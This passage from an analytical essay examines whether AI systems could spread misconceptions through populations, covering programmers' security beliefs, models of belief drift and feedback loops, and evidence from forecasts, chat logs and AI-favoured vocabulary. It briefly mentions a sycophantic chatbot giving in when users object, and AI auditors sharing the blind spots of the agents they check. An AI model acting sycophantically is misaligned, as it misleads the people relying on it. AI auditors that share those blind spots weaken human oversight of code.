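No study here has tested premise 3 for security by checking whether programmers keep false ideas they got from an AI system. The most direct test would have programmers answer questions about security concepts without AI, and compare those who trained before AI assistants were available with those who trained after.

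Bappy and colleagues come closest to making this comparison. They divided their 15 engineers into those who started their careers before AI tools, those who adopted the tools mid-career and those who had always used them. An engineer's group did not reliably predict how securely they worked. The groups averaged five people, so the study could have missed even a large difference. It also measured how the engineers performed with AI.

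A better test would use a concept inventory. One question could describe a website that adds random data to each password and stores a single SHA-256 hash of the result, then ask what a thief could do with the stolen database. One wrong option would be that the thief can do nothing because nobody can reverse a hash. The correct answer is that the thief can quickly hash guessed passwords and compare them with the stolen hashes. Another question could ask whether encryption protects a connection if the app never checks the server's certificate.

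Researchers would first need to record which security errors AI assistants commonly make in their explanations. Half the questions would cover those errors, and the other half would cover misconceptions that the assistants usually correct or rarely mention. Suppose 30% of the older group of programmers choose the misconception on both sets of questions, while 40% of the younger group do so on the first set and 34% on the second. Weaker courses or less experience could explain a rise of four points on both sets. The extra six points on the first set would be better evidence of an effect of AI, provided no other change affected only those topics.

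Age is the main difficulty, because comparing a programmer who graduated in 2019 with one who graduated last summer would mix the effect of AI with the effect of experience. The earlier graduate has had years to learn from mistakes and has probably used AI since graduating too. Exam answers from before 2021 would help if a university had kept them and was willing to set the same questions again. Otherwise, researchers would have to start repeated cohort testing now.

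The test would also need far more people than most of these studies had. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 40% on a single question, researchers would need about 350 programmers in each group. They would have to stop participants from using AI, too. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25% did so despite stricter warnings. Shen and Tamkin then switched recruitment platforms and checked screen recordings.

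Without such a test, nobody can calculate the two rates in premise 5. A rise or fall in insecure code would not show whether more programmers were acquiring misconceptions than losing them.

### Scanners, safer defaults and AI auditors

One could reply that programmers' beliefs about security no longer matter much. Scanners can look for known flaws, libraries can make the secure option the default, and AI systems can review code before anyone uses it. If these safeguards work, a programmer can be wrong about password hashing for a whole career without harming anyone.

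Mousavi and colleagues found that specifically asking Copilot for secure code helped it avoid some mistakes, although it still made others. *Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects* reports that Copilot's chat function could fix some of the flaws in Copilot's code. *Securing AI-Generated Code* proposes a system that scans AI code as soon as it is generated and repairs the flaws it finds. AI agents also help fix published vulnerabilities, and *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) examines their role in GitHub's public security notices.

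These tools also provide an outside check that programmers often lack. Insecure code can run for years without trouble, so practice alone may never reveal the mistake. A scanner that rejects MD5 and explains why can correct the programmer's misconception as well as the code. But a tool that silently replaces MD5 with bcrypt fixes only the code, so security could improve while the misconception becomes more common.

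Scanners miss some flaws because the code doesn't contain the information needed to find them. Pearce and colleagues give the example of a website that accepts uploaded files. Which file types are dangerous depends on the site, and the scanner CodeQL can't work that out from the code. CodeQL also struggled with the sizes of memory buffers. Sandoval and colleagues found that such scanners raised too many false alarms and missed too many real flaws for their study. An AI auditor that can read a project's documents should do better on questions of context.

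An auditor may still overlook the same flaws as the AI agent that wrote the code. Suppose the agent leaves a serious flaw in 10 out of 100 programs. If an AI auditor catches nine out of ten flaws, one flawed program gets through. If the auditor learned from the same outdated code as the agent and misses half of the agent's flaws, five get through. A company could reduce this overlap by using a different kind of check, such as trying to break into the finished program, which tests for the flaw directly.

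The main counterargument is that someone has to judge the audit. If an auditor reports that any logged-in user can open a certain file, a person who knows what the system is supposed to protect has to decide whether that is a flaw. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, writes in its summary of Shen and Tamkin's study that people will still need the skills to catch errors and oversee AI in high-stakes settings. However, reading all the code is becoming unrealistic. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* describes human review of agent-written code as largely infeasible.

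This counter-reply shows that some people must understand security, but not that every programmer must. Aeronautical engineers kept aircraft flying while many pilots believed the wrong theory of lift, and a small group of specialists might likewise keep software secure while many programmers misunderstand security. The specialists would have to learn the subject from sources that don't share the auditors' errors, and get enough practice at finding flaws to recognise a bad audit. Shen and Tamkin's results give reason to worry about that practice, because the programmers who had used AI fell furthest behind in finding errors.

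## When errors would accumulate in a population

Premise 5 is that people acquire a misconception from AI faster than others lose it, so the share of people who hold it rises. Nobody has measured either rate for an error that AI systems make. Without these measurements, mathematical models can still show how far the share would rise under assumed conditions, how long that would take, and which of the unknown numbers affect the result most.

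### Gains and losses in a year

Let m be the share of a group that holds a misconception, a the acquisition rate and c the correction rate. In a year, a(1 − m) of the group pick up the misconception and cm of the group lose it, so next year's share is

m + a(1 − m) − cm.

The share stops changing when gains equal losses. Setting a(1 − m) = cm and solving for m gives

m = a/(a + c).

The misconception therefore reaches everyone only if nobody ever loses it. As the share of people who hold it grows, fewer are left to acquire it and more can lose it. The share can also fall while AI systems keep making the error. If 40% of a group hold a misconception today and a/(a + c) is 17.5%, the share will drop towards 17.5%.

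The acquisition rate depends on how many people use AI, how often it makes the error, how many readers accept the error and how many keep it. Suppose that half of a group ask a chatbot about a topic each year, 5% of the replies contain the error, 85% of the people who receive it accept it, and half of those still believe it a year later. Then

a = 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.85 × 0.5 ≈ 0.0106,

or about one non-holder in 94 each year.

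These inputs are illustrative. The 85% comes from the experiment with a flawed statistics chatbot, in which learners reported about 15% of the errors, but a learner who doesn't report an error may still not believe it. The retention figure of one half is close to the share of the AI's effect that remained in one of the experiments with an invented disease. That was only minutes after the AI's help ended, so one half is probably too high for a full year.

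The table shows what follows for two correction rates. The last column assumes that developers remove the error completely.

| Correction rate | Share settles near | Time to get halfway there | Time for the number of holders to halve after a fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 17.5% | 11 years | 13.5 years |
| 20% a year | 5% | 3 years | 3 years |

The same equation gives the times. Each year, the gap between the current share and the final share is multiplied by 1 − a − c. With a correction rate of 5%, that factor is about 0.94, so the gap halves in about 11 years. A developer can correct a chatbot in a day, which reduces a to zero, but people who have already learned the error still lose it only at the correction rate. The share is then multiplied by 0.95 each year and takes 13.5 years to halve.

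The correction rate probably varies widely between misconceptions. It should be high for a drug dose ten times too large and low for a misreading of p-values, which practice seldom exposes. The spread of a misconception would also be hard to see at first. If nobody held it to begin with and the correction rate was 5%, the share of people holding it would still be under 4% after four years, about as long as ChatGPT has existed.

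Other plausible inputs give very different results. In the Munich audit of statistics feedback, two errors each reached more than four in ten students. If a chatbot made one subtle error at a similar rate of 40%, the share of people who believe it would settle at 63% with a correction rate of 5%. But if only one in twenty of the people who accept an error still believed it a year later, the original 17.5% would fall to 2%. The calculation is therefore not a forecast, but it shows that an average error rate across all topics is of little use here, because drift depends on how often AI repeats the same error.

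In a profession, the share of people who hold a misconception also changes as new graduates replace those who retire. Suppose careers last 30 years, 10% of today's staff hold the misconception, and 40% of every new class of graduates will hold it. Even if nobody changes their mind after graduating, the share will take 15 years to reach 25%.

### What correct explanations do

The calculation so far counts only a chatbot's errors. A person who holds the misconception may lose it by reading a correct explanation, so correct AI explanations raise c.

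Let U be the share of the group who consult a source each year, e the share of its explanations that contain the error, and k the chance that a reader accepts an explanation and keeps it. If correct explanations work as well on holders as flawed ones do on everyone else, then a = Uke and c = Uk(1 − e). The share settles at

Uke / (Uke + Uk(1 − e)) = e.

If people learn about a point from only one source, the share who hold the mistaken belief eventually equals that source's error rate on that point, which is 5% with the earlier numbers. If other influences also correct 5% of the people who hold it each year, the share is 4%, compared with 17.5% when the calculation ignored the chatbot's correct replies.

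Replacing one source with another therefore raises the share if the new source makes the error more often, and lowers it if less often. A chatbot that gave the 3% reading in 5% of replies would lower the share if it replaced introductory psychology textbooks, most of which give that reading. The same 5% error rate would raise the share on a point that the usual textbooks explain correctly.

This rule assumes that both sources are equally good at correcting people, which may be false. People seldom ask a chatbot about something they think they understand, and a sycophantic one may give in when they object. A lecturer can find a student's mistake in an exam paper without being asked. Let r be how well a source's correct explanations work on holders compared with how well its errors work on others. The share then settles at

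e / (e + r(1 − e)).

Suppose a chatbot makes the error 5% of the time and has an r of 0.1, while a lecturer makes it 10% of the time and has an r of 0.5. The share settles at 34% among the chatbot's users and 18% among the lecturer's students, even though the lecturer is wrong twice as often. The reverse is also possible, because corrections from AI can last at least two months when the AI knows which belief to dispute. Chatbots' rate of correcting misconceptions that users haven't mentioned may matter as much as their error rate.

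### When AI learns from the people it has taught

In the balance model, the AI's error rate stays the same whatever people believe, but in a feedback loop, people's errors enter new AI models.

A small example shows how much difference this can make. Suppose that a painkiller helps 10 more patients in 100 than a placebo does, and that every AI model overstates this figure by 1. Let x be the amount by which people's average belief is too high. In each round, people first mix their old belief with the AI's answer, giving the AI a weight of b = 0.3. They then move towards the evidence, such as new trial results, with a weight of g. If the AI's answer is too high by A, people's new error is

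(1 − g)[(1 − b)x + bA].

If developers never retrain the AI, A is always 1. Belief settles where the new error equals the old one, so x = (1 − g)[(1 − b)x + b]. Collecting the terms in x gives

x = (1 − g)b / [1 − (1 − g)(1 − b)].

If developers retrain the AI on people's beliefs after every round, the new model picks up people's error and adds its own, so A = x + 1. The bracket becomes (1 − b)x + b(x + 1), which is just x + b. Then x = (1 − g)(x + b), and

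x = (1 − g)b / g.

| Weight on evidence (g) | Final error, AI never retrained | Final error, AI retrained on beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.27/0.37 ≈ 0.73 | 0.27/0.1 = 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.15/0.65 ≈ 0.23 | 0.15/0.5 = 0.3 |

An AI that never changes cannot pull people further from the truth than it is itself, so people who ignored the evidence entirely would end up wrong by 1, the same as the AI. Retraining removes that limit, and people who ignored the evidence would move another 0.3 away from the truth in every round. Outside evidence is therefore much more valuable when the AI is retrained. Retraining makes the final error 1.3 times as large when people give the evidence half the weight, and 3.7 times as large when they give it a tenth.

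The two cases look similar in the early rounds. If people start with no error and g is 0.1, belief is wrong by 0.27 after one round in both cases. After two rounds, it is wrong by 0.44 without retraining and 0.51 with it. With retraining, the error then takes almost seven more rounds to cover half the remaining distance to 2.7.

The result depends on every new model adding the flaw again. That could happen if the flaw comes from a habit of AI writing, such as leaving out the limits of a finding. A false statement that one model happened to pick up is less likely to be added each time. If only the first model had the flaw and later ones repeated what people believed, A would equal x and the error would shrink by a tenth in every round. Developers train models on journals and trial reports as well as on popular belief. If each new model picked up only half of people's error before adding its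 own flaw, the final error for g = 0.1 would be about 1.15 instead of 2.7.

### When confidence outgrows the evidence

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) describes a feedback loop that can fix a false belief in place even though the AI has no flaw of its own. The model has N members, one AI and N − 1 people, who all estimate the same unknown quantity. At every step, each member takes a new, slightly inaccurate measurement. Each keeps a private average of their own measurements, and a combined belief that also includes what they hear from others. The AI hears from all the people, and the people hear only from the AI.

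Errors would accumulate through double counting. A person treats the AI's report as independent evidence, although it already includes her own earlier reports. She updates her belief with it and reports the result, so the AI counts her measurements again.

Whether this gets out of hand depends on trust, which in the model is the factor by which one member multiplies another's stated confidence. Suppose that the AI becomes more confident by one unit. Each person then becomes more confident by one unit times their trust in the AI. Each of the N − 1 people reports back, and the AI multiplies every report by its trust in people. The original unit has become

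(N − 1) × (AI's trust in people) × (people's trust in AI).

If this product is above 1, confidence reinforces itself and grows exponentially. Evidence from new measurements grows much more slowly, so it soon has almost no influence. With 100 people and one AI, trust of 0.1 in both directions gives a product of exactly 1 (100 × 0.1 × 0.1). Trust of 0.11 gives 1.21, so confidence grows by about 21% with each trip around the loop. In Qiu and colleagues' simulations, the group found the truth when the product was 0.9, and settled on a false value in all 15 runs when it was 1.1.

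In the theorem as printed, Qiu and colleagues state that the private averages fail to reach the true value, but they must mean the combined beliefs. A private average contains only independent measurements, so it keeps getting closer to the truth whatever the AI does. In their proof, they work with the combined belief and show that the errors from the first few steps never disappear.

A "false" belief in this theorem is any belief that isn't exactly right. If the true value is 10 and the early measurements happen to average 10.4, the group may become certain of a number close to 10.4. With 100 people measuring, the early average will usually be fairly accurate, so the group may lock in an error too small to matter. The theorem describes how a group can lock in random errors from early measurements, but not how a flaw introduced by AI systems would spread, which premise 5 depends on. The two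 problems could still combine, because lock-in makes people give new evidence less and less weight. This is like g shrinking towards zero in the painkiller example, where the error from a recurring flaw has no limit when g is zero.

The threshold may also be harder to cross than it looks. For a chatbot with a million users, the product seems to exceed 1 even at tiny levels of trust, but Qiu and colleagues point out that people trust each source less as a group grows, so a poll of five million may sway a reader less than a talk with five friends. An AI might similarly give each of its N − 1 users a weight of 1/(N − 1). The product would then equal people's trust in the AI, and lock-in would require people to trust the AI more than they trust themselves. Qiu and colleagues also name forces that work against lock-in, including fact-checking and abilities that AI models acquire without learning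 from people.

Besides analysing real chat logs, the study simulated the feedback loop between people and AI, using language models in place of people. A hundred copies of GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, each held an opinion on a topic from an online debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. They repeatedly consulted an "authority", another copy of the model that had access only to the group's beliefs. On all four topics, opinions started spread out and ended up clustered near one extreme. This is weak evidence about people, because the copies were told that the authority had expertise and instructed to take an unambiguous stance, and they received no new evidence.

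### Whose beliefs an AI learns from

A loop can also distort knowledge by giving some people's beliefs too much weight. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) starts from a standard model of social learning in which everyone receives one piece of unbiased but inaccurate information, then repeatedly averages their belief with those of the people they listen to. The group eventually agrees, and the best belief it could settle on is the simple average of all the original information.

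The population's final belief usually differs from the average of everyone's information, because people listen more to members of their own group. Suppose a majority group is twice as large as a minority group, and two people are ten times as likely to be in contact if they belong to the same group. The majority has 67% of the information but about 78% of the influence on the final belief. That figure would approach 80% as segregation became complete.

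Acemoglu and colleagues add an AI that learns from current beliefs and reports a weighted average of them to everyone. Developers could choose training weights that undo the majority's excess influence if they knew exactly how segregated society is and how much each group relies on AI, but they don't. The researchers asked whether, across many levels of segregation and all patterns of reliance, any range of training weights would improve on having no AI.

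The answer depends on how fast the AI updates. In the model, its new output is

ρ × (old output) + (1 − ρ) × (weighted average of current beliefs),

so a low ρ means fast retraining. Below a certain value of ρ, essentially no choice of weights is reliably better than having no AI, while above it a range of choices is. An AI that updates quickly reports people's current beliefs back to them, along with whatever excess influence the majority already has. One that updates slowly keeps more of the information that people had before they influenced each other.

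Giving the minority more weight helps only in a moderately segregated society. In a well-mixed society it overcorrects, and in a very segregated one the loop amplifies the minority's views instead. Giving the majority too much weight always makes matters worse. For a majority twice the minority's size, too much is anything above 80%.

The proof covers societies with strong segregation, and the threshold for ρ can't be converted into months or years, so nobody can use it to tell whether today's developers retrain too often. The model also includes no flaw in the AI and no new evidence after the start, so it shows only how a loop distorts what people already know. It still suggests how an old misconception could persist. Statisticians are a small group who mostly write for each other, while far more people write about p-values without understanding them. An AI that gave every writer equal weight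 could spread the majority's mistake to readers who would otherwise have learned from a statistician.

Acemoglu and colleagues also compare one global AI with several local ones. In this version, each group has first-hand information about only one of two topics. Each local AI covers one topic and learns only from the group informed about it. These local AIs improve learning on both topics compared with no AI. Replacing them with a single global AI worsens learning on at least one topic, because favouring the group informed about one topic means favouring the uninformed group on the other.

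This result depends largely on the assumption that the global AI uses the same training weights for every topic. A large language model might instead learn to rely on statisticians for statistics and on nurses for nursing, which would make the argument much weaker. How well current models do this is an empirical question.

Some experimental evidence supports having several systems. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (Hodel and West, 2025) divided a fixed set of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 small language models. In each round, the researchers pooled and shuffled new text generated by the models, then trained the models on it. They measured how well the models could predict genuine Wikipedia text. A single model did best over the first two or three rounds, because it had all the data, but then got rapidly worse. Over ten rounds, four models did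 best on average. Having several models remained an advantage when 10% of the training text in each round was genuine. The models were tiny by current standards, no people took part, and a model can predict text well without being right. But the experiment shows that a single model can do best in a test of one or two rounds and worst over ten.

### When people stop learning

Knowledge could also decline because AI advice is good. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) distinguishes general knowledge, such as how a disease works, from knowledge of a particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. A good decision needs both. A doctor who works through a hard case learns about the patient and adds a little to medical knowledge. She makes the effort for the patient's sake, and the contribution to medicine is a by-product. If an AI system tells her what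 to do for this patient, she has less reason to make that effort, and without it her contribution to medical knowledge is lost too.

General knowledge also goes out of date as the world changes, so a society must make some effort just to keep what it has. The model's central result concerns what happens when little general knowledge is left. If an already low stock falls to a quarter of its level, the effort needed to maintain it falls to a sixteenth. But the reward for effort falls by half, because understanding a particular case is less useful to someone who lacks the general knowledge to interpret it.

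How much people cut their effort depends on its elasticity, which is roughly the percentage by which effort falls when the reward for it falls by 1%. If the reward halves, knowledge recovers when the elasticity is below 4 and keeps shrinking when it is above 4. At an elasticity of 4, effort falls to (1/2)⁴, which is exactly the sixteenth required. At 3 it falls only to an eighth, and at 5 it falls to a thirty-second.

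When the elasticity is above 4, Acemoglu and colleagues find that general knowledge disappears if the AI's accuracy exceeds a certain threshold, no matter how much knowledge society starts with. Below that threshold, a society that starts with enough general knowledge keeps much of it, while one that starts with too little loses it all. When the elasticity is below 4, there is no sudden collapse, but a more accurate AI still leaves society with less general knowledge. Welfare at first rises with accuracy and later falls.

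This mechanism differs from the one in premise 5. In the balance model, a more accurate AI always lowers the share of people who hold a misconception, whereas here greater accuracy leaves people ignorant. They don't become confident in false beliefs, because people in this model always know how uncertain they are. The mechanism affects drift indirectly, through the correction rate. If fewer people understand a subject well enough to spot errors, those who hold misconceptions will lose them more slowly. In the first example, halving the correction rate from 5% to 2.5% raises the final share from 17.5% to 30%.

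Critics have objected to several of the model's assumptions. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, note that its results depend on the elasticity of effort, which nobody has measured. They expect it to vary between occupations. Doctors, lawyers and engineers have licences and reputations to protect and face legal liability, so they will not stop learning just because a machine answers well. People whose effort nobody checks may respond much more strongly. A single elasticity for all of society hides these differences, and any collapse might be confined to a few fields.

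Kallel and El Louadi also object that the basic model allows AI to use general knowledge but not to create it. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, has already added a great deal to biologists' shared knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues partly answer this objection in an extension where AI produces some general knowledge. The stock of general knowledge then never falls to zero, although more accurate AI advice still reduces it. But AI contributes only a fixed amount in this extension. If AI creates more general knowledge as it becomes more accurate, as Kallel and El Louadi think it may, the stock could rise instead.

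Kallel and El Louadi's other objections are weaker or concern policy. The model has fixed categories of knowledge, so it leaves out new skills such as judging an AI's output. People have also raised similar alarms before, beginning with Socrates, who feared that writing would make learners forgetful. Kallel and El Louadi concede that this history is weak evidence, because earlier tools stored and transmitted ideas, whereas AI can do the reasoning itself. Finally, they doubt Acemoglu and colleagues' suggestion that a regulator could withhold AI advice until general knowledge recovers and then cap its accuracy. No company wants to make its product worse, and countries would struggle to agree on a limit. Better sharing of what people learn would avoid this problem, and in the model it always helps.

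Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, points out that everyone in the model is the same age and works for the same reward. Real societies have older experts who teach, write standards and correct younger colleagues. Their main aim is to pass on what they know, so AI advice on individual cases does not remove their reason to do this work. Their contribution would keep general knowledge above zero, much as AI's own contribution does in the extension. This is a good objection to the prediction of complete collapse, but it may postpone the problem more than solve it, because these experts had to learn their subject as beginners, and the model is about what happens to beginners' reasons for learning.

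### Why some people have to keep checking

Biologists and anthropologists have long studied a similar problem, in which people can either learn something for themselves or copy someone who already knows it. In 1988 the anthropologist Alan Rogers described a paradox about this problem, and *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) applies it to AI.

Suppose people gain 1 point for being right and lose 0.2 points for finding out the answer themselves, and the right answer changes in one generation out of ten. People who find out for themselves are always right, so they score 0.8. Copiers avoid that loss, but they are right only if the person they copy was right and the answer hasn't changed since. When nearly everyone finds out for themselves, copiers are right about 90% of the time and average about 0.9, so copying spreads. As it spreads, more people copy other copiers, and more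 of what they copy is out of date. Copying stops spreading when copiers are right only 80% of the time, because they then average 0.8 too. At that point about 44% of people still find out for themselves, since (0.44 + 0.56 × 0.8) × 0.9 ≈ 0.8. The population's average score is then 0.8, the same as if nobody copied.

Copying is therefore worthwhile only while enough other people still learn at first hand. If the cost of learning at first hand is 0.4 instead, copying spreads until copiers are right only 60% of the time and just 17% of people still learn at first hand. Le reaches a similar result for people who can ask an AI model instead of investigating, when developers train the next model on what those people write. The model's error rate ends up equal to the cost of learning at first hand.

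Le distinguishes outdated copies, which faithfully repeat something that used to be true, such as the old definition of the kilogram, from poor copies, which are worse versions of something still true, such as a finding without its conditions. In one experiment, Le trained a simple language model on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, then trained each new model on text from the previous one. After 12 generations, the training text contained 20% as many of the book's rarer words as at the start. The figure was 49% when 10% of each generation's text came directly from the book, and 86% when half did. In another experiment, with 2,000 invented facts, the models gave more outdated answers when the facts changed faster. Qualifications and exceptions may be at similar risk to rare words, since people repeat them less often than the main claim, though losing rare words is not the same as gaining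 a misconception.

According to Le, earlier researchers solved the paradox by showing that a population does better than Rogers predicted if people copy first, test what they copied and investigate for themselves when it fails. Collins and colleagues recently found the same in a simulation of people who learn from AI and can override it. Copying saves effort, and the investigations provide a steady supply of new evidence. A sensible person might use a chatbot in the same way, checking its answers and looking into the ones that fail.

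Testing what you copy works only if a wrong answer fails the test. Code that crashes fails immediately, but a student can apply the 3% reading to her own data and see nothing wrong. When flaws are subtle, people who test what they copy may therefore do little better than people who don't, unless the test would give a different result if the explanation were false.

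## Whether drift has been observed so far

To observe drift, researchers would have to see a particular misconception become more common over several years. Researchers studying AI's influence on whole populations have tracked other things, such as forecasts, topics of conversation, word choice and school test scores. They found that AI can change how large groups of people write and talk within a year or two, but they have not shown that it changes how many people believe something false. The most direct test was too weak to detect a small effect.

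### Forecasts before and after ChatGPT

On the website Metaculus, people estimate the probability of future events, such as a law passing by a certain date. The site combines their estimates into a community forecast and records how it changes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) used this record to test whether AI models make the same errors and whether people have picked them up.

Spiro gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 questions whose outcomes were already known. Each model's error was its forecast minus the outcome, which counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The errors of GPT-4o and Claude were correlated at 0.82, and those of the other two pairs at 0.75 and 0.74. All three models tended to overestimate the chance that events would happen. Spiro concludes that they are in effect one source "with noise".

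The correlations exaggerate how alike the models are, because subtracting the same outcome from two forecasts makes the errors similar even if the forecasters are independent. Suppose two people each toss their own coin to choose between a forecast of 30% and one of 70%, and half of the events happen. Whenever an event happens, both forecasts are too low, and whenever it doesn't, both are too high. The outcome has a variance of 0.25 and each person's forecast has a variance of 0.04, so the correlation between their errors is

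0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04) ≈ 0.86.

That is higher than for any pair of AI models, even though the two people's forecasts have nothing in common. The models were more accurate than coin tosses, so the shared outcome should explain less of their correlation, though probably still a good part of it. Applying the same calculation to individual human forecasters on the same questions would show how much correlation is left to explain. Counting how often models choose the same wrong option, as Kim and colleagues did, gives better evidence of correlated errors.

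Spiro then looked for AI's influence on people, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Suppose the community gave an event a 40% chance in October 2022 and 45% the following February, and an AI model gives it 70%. The community has moved towards the model, but if the event later happened, forecasters may simply have been following the news. Spiro separated the two explanations with the equation

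change in forecast = β₀ + β₁ × (outcome − old forecast) + β₂ × (AI forecast − old forecast).

Here β₁ measures movement towards the truth, and β₂ measures any further movement towards the AI. Community forecasts tended to move in the AI's direction (correlation 0.20, p = 0.007). After controlling for movement towards the truth, β₂ was only 0.023 and not statistically significant (p = 0.36). In the example, where the AI is 30 points above the community, a β₂ of 0.023 would mean the community moves 0.7 points towards the AI.

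This result is weak evidence that AI had no influence. If the true effect were 0.023, a study of this size would have about a 23% chance of detecting it. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.027 to 0.073, so it includes effects larger than the estimated pull of the truth, 0.061. Spiro suggests that about 500 questions would be enough to detect an effect of 0.023 reliably, but the study's standard error implies about 1,300.

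The timing is a bigger problem than the sample size. Spiro compared the last forecast before November 2022 with the first one after 1 February 2023, when ChatGPT had been available for only two months, so the test doesn't measure any later influence. Spiro also used models released after the version of ChatGPT that people had that winter. If the earlier version would have given different forecasts, the study was partly checking for movement toward the wrong forecasts.

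Metaculus users are also among the people least likely to pick up errors from AI. Their community forecast had an average squared error of 0.084, against 0.161 for the best of the three models, so they had little reason to defer to the models. Forecasters also eventually learn whether each event happened, whereas a student with the 3% reading of the p-value may never find out that she is wrong. In addition, the site reports a median, which hardly moves if a minority of users copy a chatbot.

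In a third test, Spiro compared the patterns of human and AI bias across subject categories. If AI models overestimate technological progress more than the chance of wars, for example, people who learn from them might start to do the same. The correlation between human and AI biases was already 0.87 before ChatGPT, and it fell to −0.28 afterwards. Spiro suggests that the models had learned biases people already held, and that forecasters may since have become wary of them.

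That may be right, and it would fit the finding that AI models often choose students' most common wrong answers. But the comparison uses five categories, two of which contained only six and eight questions after ChatGPT's launch, and the change in correlation could easily be due to chance (p = 0.92). People and AI models were also scored against the same outcomes, so if unexpectedly few events in a category happened, both would seem to have overestimated it.

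### What people bring up with chatbots

Qiu and colleagues looked for signs of a feedback loop in WildChat, a set of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with OpenAI's models over a year through a free website. They expected that new versions of a model, trained on more recent human data, would reinforce ideas that were already popular, and that users would then bring up a narrower range of ideas.

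To measure that range, they had a language model list the concepts in each conversation, such as "climate change" or "prenatal checkup". They then arranged 5.4 million concepts in a tree, with similar concepts in small clusters and those clusters inside larger ones. For any two concepts, they found the smallest cluster that contains both and divided the size of the whole tree by the size of that cluster. If T is the number of concepts in the tree and R is the average of this ratio over random pairs, diversity is

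1 − log R / log T.

Suppose the tree has a million concepts. If random pairs have nothing in common except the tree itself, R is 1 and diversity is 1. If every pair shares a cluster of 1,000 concepts, R is 1,000 and diversity is 0.5. If all the concepts are identical, diversity is 0.

Qiu and colleagues focused on concepts related to morality, politics or religion. The diversity of these concepts fell over the year in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5. When the researchers included all concepts, diversity fell for both models. They can't fully explain the difference between the models. People may have used them for different kinds of work, but that would not easily explain such a large gap on moral and political topics.

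The results for model updates were more consistent. The data covered three dates when the website switched to a newer model version, one for GPT-4 and two for GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend in diversity turned significantly downwards each time. For the second GPT-3.5 update, however, most of the alternative measures showed no significant change, and one pointed upwards (p = 0.06). Among the 1% of people who used the site most, all six measures pointed to lower diversity after updates, but only two of these results were significant.

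Diversity could have fallen for reasons other than a feedback loop. A new version may be better at some tasks, so people use it for those tasks more often, or an update may coincide with the end of a school term. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence early-stage and say they are not certain what caused the drops. They propose experiments that randomly alter the replies some users see.

Even if the feedback loop is real, a loss of variety doesn't necessarily mean that beliefs are becoming less accurate. Accuracy can also fall while variety rises, as it would if half of a class that understood p-values later picked up the 3% reading. In Qiu and colleagues' mathematical model of lock-in, a loss of diversity is an early sign that a group is settling on a false belief, but a group that is learning the truth would also lose diversity.

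Their measure also can't show whether beliefs are true or false, because it records topics and not what people say about them. Someone who writes that vaccines cause autism and someone who writes that they don't would both add "vaccines" and "autism" to the list.

### AI's favourite words

Chatbots use some words, such as "delve" and "meticulous", more often than people do, and researchers can trace how these words spread. The clearest change is in scientific writing. In *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) checked 1.2 million biomedical papers from 2017 to 2025 for 379 words that became unusually common after ChatGPT appeared.

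One of these words is "these". If the trend from 2018 to 2022 had continued, about 33% of abstracts in December 2025 would have contained it, but 50% did. Suppose that a share x of the abstracts had help from AI, and that all of those contained the word. Then

0.33(1 − x) + x = 0.50,

which gives x = 0.17/0.67, or about 25%. The true share must be higher, since some AI-assisted abstracts will not contain "these". When Holzwarth and colleagues used many of the words together, they estimated that 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers from that month had help from AI. An earlier study, *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024), could show only that AI had processed at least 10% of abstracts in 2024.

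Within about three years, a few companies' products affected the wording of most papers in this field. But an AI model can put "delve" into a paper without the author adopting the word. Many authors probably used AI only to improve their English. An estimated 28% of papers from the UK and 85% from South Korea had AI help in 2025.

In passages of equal length, signs of AI were about twice as common in discussion sections (68%) as in methods sections (32%). This difference is relevant to false beliefs because authors use the discussion to explain what their results mean, and AI summaries of research often claim more than the studies support. If authors let such claims through, readers and later AI models could learn them from the published paper. Word counts can't show whether this has happened, because they don't distinguish minor edits from new conclusions.

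Unscripted speech is better evidence than writing that people have learned something from AI, because people can't paste a chatbot's words into a live conversation. In *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) compared 22 million words from science and technology podcasts before and after 2022. Twenty words that AI favours became about 23% more common on average, although "realm" and "crucial" became significantly less common. The words' synonyms hardly changed. Anderson and colleagues leave open whether AI caused the increase, because some of these words could have been coming into fashion anyway.

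*Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) makes a stronger case that AI was the cause. Its latest version covers about 825,000 unscripted podcast episodes up to April 2026. The researchers estimated how often each word would have been used without ChatGPT, based on words that AI does not favour and whose use had followed a similar path before the launch. Between 13 and 18 months after the launch, science and technology podcasts used "delve" about 44% more often than estimated. When the researchers repeated the analysis with various false, earlier launch dates, the words AI favours most showed no such rise.

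Use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024. In the last six months of the data, the word was 15% less common in science and technology podcasts than predicted. By then it was well known as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's newer models used it less. Other words, including "boast" and "meticulous", remained more common than predicted.

Yakura and colleagues also tested directly whether people keep using a chatbot's words after they stop talking to it. They had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the participants described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 people noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

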